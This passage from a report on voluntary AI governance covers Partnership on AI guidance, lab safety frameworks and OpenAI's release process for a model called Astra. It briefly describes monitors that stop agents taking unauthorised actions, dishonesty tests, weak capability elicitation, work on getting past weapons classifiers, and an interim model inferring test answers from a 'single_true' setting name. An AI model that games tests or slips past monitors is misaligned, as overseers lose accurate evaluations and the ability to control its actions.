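Before development, the lab should write a "pre-systems card" that explains how it intends to train, test and evaluate the model. PAI also recommends, beyond the baseline, a safety case arguing that the model is safe enough to develop. The lab would have to make this argument before building the model, whereas the safety case on biological weapons risk in the previous section supported a decision to release one. The lab should then start with smaller versions, test them for risks as it goes, and secure the model against theft.

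Before release, the lab should test the model itself, commission independent red teamers, and give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to run their own tests. It should publish its test results and a list of the model's "key ingredients", such as its architecture, computing power and approach to training data, except where the information would be too dangerous to share. It should also limit misuse through measures such as identity checks and content filters.

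After release, the lab should watch for misuse and report critical incidents to regulators and business partners. It should already have criteria for restricting the model to fewer uses, suspending it for repairs or retiring it.

If the lab keeps the same model closed, only eight of the 22 guidelines appear in PAI's checklist for closed release.

| Stage | Restricted | Closed | What closed release leaves out |
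|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 5 | 4 | Pre-systems card |
| Before deployment | 6 | 2 | Outside evaluations, public reporting, advice for other developers, safeguards against unsafe uses |
| After deployment | 4 | 0 | Monitoring, incident reporting, retirement policy, transparency reports |
| Effects on society | 7 | 2 | Third-party inspection, human rights checks, feedback channels, labels for AI-generated content, warnings about severe job losses |
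| Total | 22 | 8 | |

The lab would still test the model internally and commission outside red teamers, who would have some chance to find problems. Some of the other omissions are reasonable, such as instructions for outside developers, who cannot use the model. But the lack of a monitoring guideline is harder to justify. Employees can misuse a model, and a model that acts on its own could damage the company's systems or reach other people's. The closed checklist also has no guideline on public reporting, so a lab could use a powerful model for months before the public learned what its tests had found. Under the closed checklist, companies are even supposed to follow that missing guideline when they disclose red team findings.

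PAI also defines closed release inconsistently. Its website describes a model still under confidential development. Its checklists for restricted and open release describe a model that a company builds directly into its products without releasing it publicly. The closed checklist has a box that repeats the definition of restricted release, apparently by mistake. If closed release includes models inside consumer products, then PAI has removed monitoring and incident reporting for models that could affect millions of people. PAI says that building models into products this way may become more common, and compares it to recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on services such as social media.

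### Open models and the companies that use them

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, other people can copy and change the model, and the lab cannot recall those copies. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) therefore divides responsibility among the companies that train open models, those who modify them, the hosting services that distribute them and the developers who build applications with them. It groups their work into preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. For each measure, PAI names a primary actor and sometimes a secondary one to support it.

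A company that trains an open image generator should remove child sexual abuse material from the training data, for example by checking the data against databases of known images. It should also test whether people could undo the model's safeguards by training it further. PAI cites a suggestion that open models should be tested to a higher standard than closed ones, because there are fewer ways to fix problems later.

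An adapter might then train the model to produce product photographs. It should add safeguards for that use and could try to preserve the existing ones. A hosting service such as Hugging Face could review the model's documentation, handle complaints, and suspend users who break its rules. A developer who builds the model into a shopping app should filter the model's output, tell viewers that the pictures are AI-generated, and monitor how people use the app.

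PAI acknowledges that these measures have limits. A hosting service can monitor a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that someone has downloaded. A developer's licence can forbid harmful uses, but usually only the rights holder can enforce it, and users may switch to models with fewer restrictions. Hosting services that review models before accepting them slow down developers who update their work often, and may start to look like publishers rather than neutral platforms. Perhaps for these reasons, PAI often writes that a company "could" do something rather than that it should.

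### Synthetic media and the case reports

PAI has gone further in getting companies to explain how they apply its advice on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI. It launched its framework in February 2023 with the support of over a dozen companies, media organisations and non-profits. The framework has separate practices for those who build the tools, those who create the content and those who distribute it. It relies heavily on disclosure, which can be direct, such as a label that a viewer or listener can notice, or indirect, such as a watermark embedded in the file that software can detect.

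Supporters of the framework write case reports about how they applied it. A year after the launch, PAI announced the first collection on Business Wire, with reports from the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and others. The BBC described using AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity. Canada's CBC News described deciding not to use AI to conceal a source's identity. The two broadcasters handled similar problems differently, so the framework evidently leaves a lot to judgement. But because both published their reasons, other newsrooms can learn from them and critics can question them.

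PAI released more cases in November 2024, as Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly* describes. Google and two non-profits, Meedan and Code for Africa, submitted the last round. In all, 18 organisations submitted cases, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The case reports are better evidence than a signature on a list of principles because they describe actual decisions. But organisations write these reports about themselves, and a company has little reason to write about a decision it regrets. PAI said in 2023 that it also planned yearly case examples or another form of public reporting for the model deployment guidance.

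Disclosure also has technical limits. PAI wrote in 2024 that there was no robust way to mark AI-generated text, whether from open or closed models. Anyone who runs an open text model on their own computer can leave out the step that adds the watermark. Watermarks for images, audio and video were more promising.

### Agents and assurance

PAI has more recently turned to AI agents, which use digital tools to take actions such as booking a flight or sending a payment. In September 2025 it published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper's 13 authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and civil society groups, as well as Peter Cihon of GitHub, lead author of the 2021 survey of corporate governance. The paper recommends automated systems that monitor an agent as it works and either stop it or alert a person when something seems wrong.

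How much monitoring an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that drafts a biography for a website needs little monitoring, because its user can correct mistakes. An agent that can choose its own tools, remember earlier sessions and transfer money needs much more. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so the monitoring system has to catch the error before the money leaves. The paper recommends checks before and during an action and across the whole series of steps, since no single check catches everything.

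The authors acknowledge that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people with warnings or miss the most important failures. Srikumar defends the expense in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, arguing that restrictions on what an agent may do work only against failures people can predict, and that monitoring is needed for the rest.

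Monitoring also requires good records. According to PAI's summary of its paper *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the software frameworks used to build agents do not consistently produce the records that businesses need to monitor those agents. Brundage and colleagues called for audit trails in 2020, and this finding suggests that developers still could not count on them for agents.

PAI's other recent project is on AI assurance, which means assessing, through external audits and other methods, whether AI systems are safe, perform well and comply with the rules. PAI's white paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* maps the organisations and tools involved and concludes that efforts are fragmented and incomplete. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, which PAI published in March 2026, argues that outside assessors must earn trust by being impartial, competent and professional.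 *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) looks at developing economies, where legal and political obstacles and a shortage of capacity make assurance harder.

PAI runs the series with Resaro, according to their *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026). Resaro is a PAI partner that sells AI assurance, so it would benefit if demand for assurance grew. A company that does this work can supply practical knowledge, but its involvement raises the same question about impartiality that PAI wants assessors to answer.

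### PAI, GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety. In its guidance, PAI refers developers to the Forum for help with methods of testing models and assessing new risks.

| | PAI | GovAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies, civil society, academics and media | No member organisations; employs researchers | AI companies |
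| Harms covered | Discrimination, deceptive media, job losses, environmental damage and catastrophic misuse | Mainly large-scale risks from advanced AI | Mainly severe risks to public safety and security |
| Audience | AI developers, businesses that use AI, and governments | Labs, governments and researchers | Mainly its members and others who work on frontier safety |
| Method | Joint drafting, public comment and case reports | Research, surveys, advice and fellowships | Technical work and information sharing among companies |
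| Enforcement | None | None | No legal power over its members |

The Forum has an advantage on sensitive technical questions because companies may be more willing to discuss a dangerous weakness in their models with other companies than in front of campaigners. PAI is better placed to ask whether a practice is acceptable to the people it affects, since more of their representatives take part. GovAI can publish a proposal without first getting companies to agree to it.

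### Funding, board and partners

A coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions set up the Partnership on AI (PAI), according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft initially supported it with multi-year grants. In 2025, companies still provided 53% of its revenue, and philanthropy provided the other 47%.

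PAI is small compared with the companies it advises. It took in $6.5 million and spent about $8.0 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. In 2024 it took in $9.0 million and spent $8.4 million, according to Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026).

Several rules limit the influence companies can buy. PAI treats their main contributions as general support, so a company cannot earmark that money for a particular project. The board must have equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations, and Google and DeepMind share a seat. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. PAI says these rules stop directors from dictating its recommendations, even when they conflict with the founding companies' profits.

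The rules are sensible, but companies keep some influence. A company can stop giving even if it cannot choose what its money pays for, and PAI would struggle to replace half its income. Board members from companies also help decide which subjects PAI studies and which organisations may join. PAI's founding chair came from Microsoft. Jerremy Holland of Apple was chair in 2023 and still held the post when PAI gave him an award in 2025.

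The Partnership on AI (PAI) had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and added 13 more in 2025. The partner list in its 2025 report includes OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. It also includes the ACLU, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that works on AI. Anthropic, GovAI and CSER are not on the list.

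Despite their absence, they have some ties to PAI. Staff from Anthropic and GovAI worked on the model deployment guidance, and Srikumar sits on CSER's advisory board. But Anthropic is the only one of the three frontier labs that is neither a partner nor part of a partner company, so even unanimous agreement among PAI's partners cannot settle frontier practice.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined PAI hoping to influence how companies behave, and resigned in October 2020. It said it had learned from other members but that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking. In its resignation letter, it said it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

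Access Now was also campaigning for governments to ban uses of facial recognition and other biometric technology that enable mass surveillance. A campaigner who wants a ban may gain little from helping to write good practice for the technology. Even a modest role in the drafting can make the result look more widely supported than it is, and meetings take time away from campaigning for a law.

PAI's governance rules address part of this criticism. Equal numbers on the board give non-profits a real say, and the limits on directors make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome finding. However, companies can still ignore the recommendations of a board that treats civil society fairly, and one of Access Now's main complaints was that companies ignored civil society.

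The ACLU offers a better argument for staying. It has campaigned against Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police while both belonged to the partnership. Esha Bhandari, an ACLU lawyer who served on PAI's steering committee for AI safety, said in PAI's 2023 press release that updated regulation was urgently needed. She also supported the guidance, because it covers the development of models before they have a particular use that would clearly trigger regulation. On this view, a group can help write voluntary practices and still demand a law.

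Whether that work is worth a campaigner's time depends on what the companies do afterwards. PAI now publishes reviews of what they do. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes one, which covers how 13 developers document the effects of their models. Campaigners can use those reviews to press companies whether or not they belong to PAI.

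## The labs: writing their own safety frameworks

PAI asks companies to decide in advance when they should not release a model, but it leaves them to choose the capability thresholds. The frontier labs have chosen theirs in their safety frameworks, and they argue that, at least for now, they are the right ones to make that choice.

A lab sees its models before anyone else does. In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. One night it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, and it published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A law that applied only at release would have come too late to affect how OpenAI handled the model internally.

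Labs can also change their rules quickly, faster than most legislatures could. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.0, from February 2026, had a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers noticed that this could mean either that models improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Five weeks later, Anthropic specified that it meant the first (Anthropic, 2026).

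But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic had the power to relax a deadline it had itself missed.

Voluntary rules can also show legislators which rules are workable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes safety frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful lab also changes its competitors, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, according to Amodei's *We Must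 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible.

In the same essay, Amodei recommends that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A company may therefore voluntarily do much less than its own chief executive thinks is wise. Amodei also wants legislation, rather than leaving labs to write all the rules indefinitely.

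### METR's proposal and the first frameworks

The idea of a safety framework owes much to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, it proposed that labs adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a lab would state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. It would also explain how it would test its models and how others could check that it was following the policy.

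METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought catastrophic risks were remote. The two groups could agree on what a lab should do if a danger appeared, even if they disagreed about how soon that would happen.

Anthropic consulted METR on its own policy, which it published on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger protections than the one before. As GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time, a promise it later dropped.

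OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish their own frameworks.

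The labs also read one another's work. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and to METR.

### How a framework works

All three frameworks start from a harm. The lab then sets a threshold at a capability that would make the harm much more likely.

Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which could be used in an attack that causes catastrophic damage. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users, such as some biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and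 uses security controls to stop people from stealing the model.

A separate threshold covers novel weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Here Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from the world's top few hundred or so. The safeguards should be harder to defeat, because the attackers would have more money and skill.

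Labs try to test early enough to build safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. But a model may score low only because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and taking its best answer. A lab that leaves out such techniques could conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

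### The three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's text is the oldest. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra in September.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
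|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI |
| Thresholds | Four, with separate ones for known and novel weapons | "High" and "Critical" for each harm | "Critical Capability Levels", with "Tracked Capability Levels" for some harms |
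| Required safeguards | Classifiers, access controls and security for weapons; logging, security research and alignment tests for automated research | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Security and deployment measures matched to the capability |
| Conditions for halting | No unconditional rule; some commitments depend on competitors | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; development stops at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Google must judge the risk acceptable |
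| Terms for changing it | The board approves changes after consulting a trust that elects some directors; Anthropic publishes each change by the day it takes effect | OpenAI can revise it, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections | Google can revise it as it identifies new risks |

Differences in which harms the frameworks cover can change how a model is classified. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model would not cross one for that ability alone.

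OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version does not. According to The Decoder, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He points out that the old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which sounds severe.

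On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. It brings back manipulation and also covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The EU code calls for developers to assess the same four risks. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The company now has a list of harms that follows the law in addition to the one it chose itself.

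Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that a developer show that even state-backed attackers could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not bypass the rules on internal use. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models for dangerous goals. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because less careful rivals might then overtake it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had made a stronger promise, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

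Some of Anthropic's plans now appear in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had said beforehand what would count as success.

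OpenAI's framework has clearer conditions for stopping, but they depend on what OpenAI counts as sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how confident the company must be that they work, so it has committed to little. OpenAI has recently been more specific about some measures, making two claims that an auditor could check. In November 2026 it said that it trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

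*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links OpenAI's clause on rivals to competitive pressure to deploy models quickly. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic has also tied some of its commitments to competitors' behaviour. A customer or regulator trying to predict what either lab will do therefore has to predict what its rivals will do as well.

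The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework raised one of its security standards and added the tracked levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but its new governance section thin. The company still relies mostly on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable.

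### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists 12 companies with published policies. The list includes Meta and xAI but no developer based in mainland China. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the policies, among them Meta's but not xAI's.

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta started from specific catastrophes and assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. This test focuses attention on what a model would change. But once several dangerous models are available, a company can argue that its own is no longer unique.

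xAI's framework of August 2025 set numerical limits on its models' behaviour. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders could check these figures fairly easily, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

Leading Chinese developers have mostly made promises as a group. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments on testing, security and transparency through a Chinese industry alliance, but these did not include capability thresholds. Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul promise to publish a framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, came closer to the Western approach in July 2025 by publishing a framework with thresholds for severe risks.

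### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs also work together on their frameworks through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024, but xAI and the Chinese developers did not, so the Forum, like PAI, does not include every frontier developer.

Part of its work is a series of technical reports on how to carry out a safety framework, including how to classify risks and set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports help companies that have a framework but are unsure how to design a good test. They also give the labs a common vocabulary, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework links to them.

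In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. For example, if one lab finds a new way to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, it can warn the others before the method spreads, without publishing a warning that would help attackers. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies share, or whether they hold back information that would embarrass them.

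The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models and ways to test for them. The fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the founding companies and philanthropists. In some cases, researchers also get better access to models. But much as at PAI, some of the money comes from the companies whose products the researchers study.

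### Vague and self-chosen thresholds

The most serious objection to the frameworks is that the same lab chooses which harms to cover, writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Phrases such as "significantly help" give it room to decide that a model falls just short of a threshold. It can also change a threshold when its models get close. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework, which largely dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI is changing the thresholds because they are out of date or because they have become inconvenient.

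The labs reply that the science does not yet allow precise thresholds. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

Anthropic tried to be more precise in its first policy, which called for a safety margin large enough that a model could grow to six times its scale before becoming dangerous. A year later it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence. By February 2026 it found it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and said its judgements were more subjective than it would like. It now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, but admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

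Anthropic's most quantitative threshold also supports this reply. A lab crosses the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so the lab would need an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

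The measurement is difficult because Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. It also has to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review, wrote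 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts the progress Anthropic expects as well as the progress it has seen. But readers could not check the expectation, because Anthropic had not published enough of its forecasts.

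So the number did not settle the question, even among well-informed people, but it was still useful. Because Anthropic had written it down, METR could compare it with the company's private data and say that the public report understated the acceleration. METR could not have been so precise if the policy had only promised to watch for rapid progress.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for common safety standards. The company considers perplexity the most promising basis for thresholds, alongside other tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Labs could compare their models fairly easily if they all used the same text and method, but the score would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon or hide its behaviour from monitors.

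Better measurements would make the thresholds less vague, but labs would still choose and interpret their own. The uncertainty is a reason to give that job to someone else, because whoever interprets a vague threshold has more freedom, and a lab has a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic largely accepts this, and says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

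## How a lab carries out its policy from test to release

A capability threshold affects a release only if someone at the lab tests the model, decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and acts on that decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns most of this work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because it was the first model the company rated Critical, the framework's highest level.

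### From forecast to monitoring

In OpenAI's process, the Safety Advisory Group is an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company, and "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone they designate. The table follows the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law.

| Step | Who acts | Document | Who can stop or delay the process |
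|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Safety staff | Threat model, which the advisory group approves | Leadership |
| Tests | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Capabilities Report | The advisory group can ask for more tests |
| Safeguards | Safety and security staff | Safeguards Report | The advisory group can ask for more evidence or recommend changes |
| Decision | Leadership | Record of the advisory group's recommendation and reasons | Leadership; the board can reverse its decision |
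| Publication | OpenAI | System card and model report | Leadership |
| After release | Monitoring and incident response teams | Incident reports and updates to the model report | Response teams can contain an incident; leadership or the board can go further |

OpenAI usually applies its safety framework to models it plans to release. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, staff also assess a version from partway through training. OpenAI promises to start building safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, because otherwise it could finish the model and have no safeguards for it.

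Most of the tests are automated. For each one, staff decide in advance what score would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. If the scores are inconclusive, the advisory group can order slower work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

The scores still need interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. The threshold that suggests danger is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%). But it refused some questions or answered them only in part, and a refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that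 counted those 16 responses as correct, which raised the total to 54 (90%), above the threshold. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons.

Tests can also go wrong in unexpected ways. In one that OpenAI is retiring, a model must identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some interim model versions inferred that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true".

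Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group can then find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The scores alone do not determine the finding, as the group also considers how reliable the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the next document is the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. This is close to a safety case, although the framework commits OpenAI to publishing only some information about the safeguards. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or say that the safeguards are inadequate and propose different ones. It should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so reviewers are expected to consider the downsides of delaying a release.

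OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model, and the company then publishes a system card with the test results and its reasons for release. It can leave out details for safety or to protect its intellectual property. It also writes a model report for legal purposes. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal framework has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

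In the model report, OpenAI has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that explanation outdated. Every six months, it considers whether to update the report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. A company that releases models quickly could use the last exception often.

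After release, the work passes to other teams. According to OpenAI (2025), its platform safety teams monitor how people use the models, act against those who break the rules, and report what they learn to the teams that build safeguards. Automated monitoring, an employee, a user or the press may reveal an incident. Response teams then contain it, look for the cause and check whether the law requires them to report it.

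Astra also has monitors that look for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If one pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action before the model continues. When a business runs Astra through its own software, the task just stops. OpenAI expects these monitors to interrupt some legitimate work, particularly long tasks. Some customers will therefore have a reason to ask for looser settings.

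### Who advises and who decides

The labs give their internal bodies different powers. In the table, the description of Anthropic's release decisions comes from its 2025 policy, and the Google DeepMind entry comes from the February 2025 version of its framework.

| Lab | Body | What it does | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards | Decides with the chief executive |
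| Anthropic | Board | Receives the decision and the evidence before release | Oversees management |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the same material and elects some directors | Advises, with indirect power through the board |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Reviews both reports and makes a recommendation | Advises |
| OpenAI | Leadership | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | Decides |
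| OpenAI | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Oversees; the full board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council | Review and approve plans for models that approach a threshold | Approve plans, but their power to stop a release is unclear |

OpenAI's advisory group is weaker than its place in the process suggests. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says in its framework does not have the ability to "filibuster". Under the three lines of defence scheme, the group would belong with the people who challenge the builders. It could not serve as internal audit, because it depends on the executives whose decisions it reviews.

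It is reasonable to argue for this arrangement because someone has to be accountable for a release, and a committee that could block every decision might also delay an urgent safety measure. But the rule lets leadership release a model without the group, as well as pause one. OpenAI could have let its chief executive stop a model alone but required the group's agreement to release it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also finds that outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It recommends that Google DeepMind have an executive risk officer and an independent audit, much as Schuett recommended for labs in general.

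Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's group because the officer shares the decision with the chief executive, which seems to amount to a veto. But the officer is an employee, and under the 2025 policy the board and the trust learned of the decision after the two had made it. The trust's members are better placed to object because they have no financial stake in Anthropic, but their main power is choosing directors, which is too slow to affect a particular release.

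The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, so the grades alone are weak evidence about the review bodies.

OpenAI's board has the strongest formal power, since it can reverse a release decision. But directors need to know that something is wrong before they can use that power, and leadership writes the reports they can demand. Employees provide a modest check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so some of them could find out if leadership overrode the group.

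### The Astra decision

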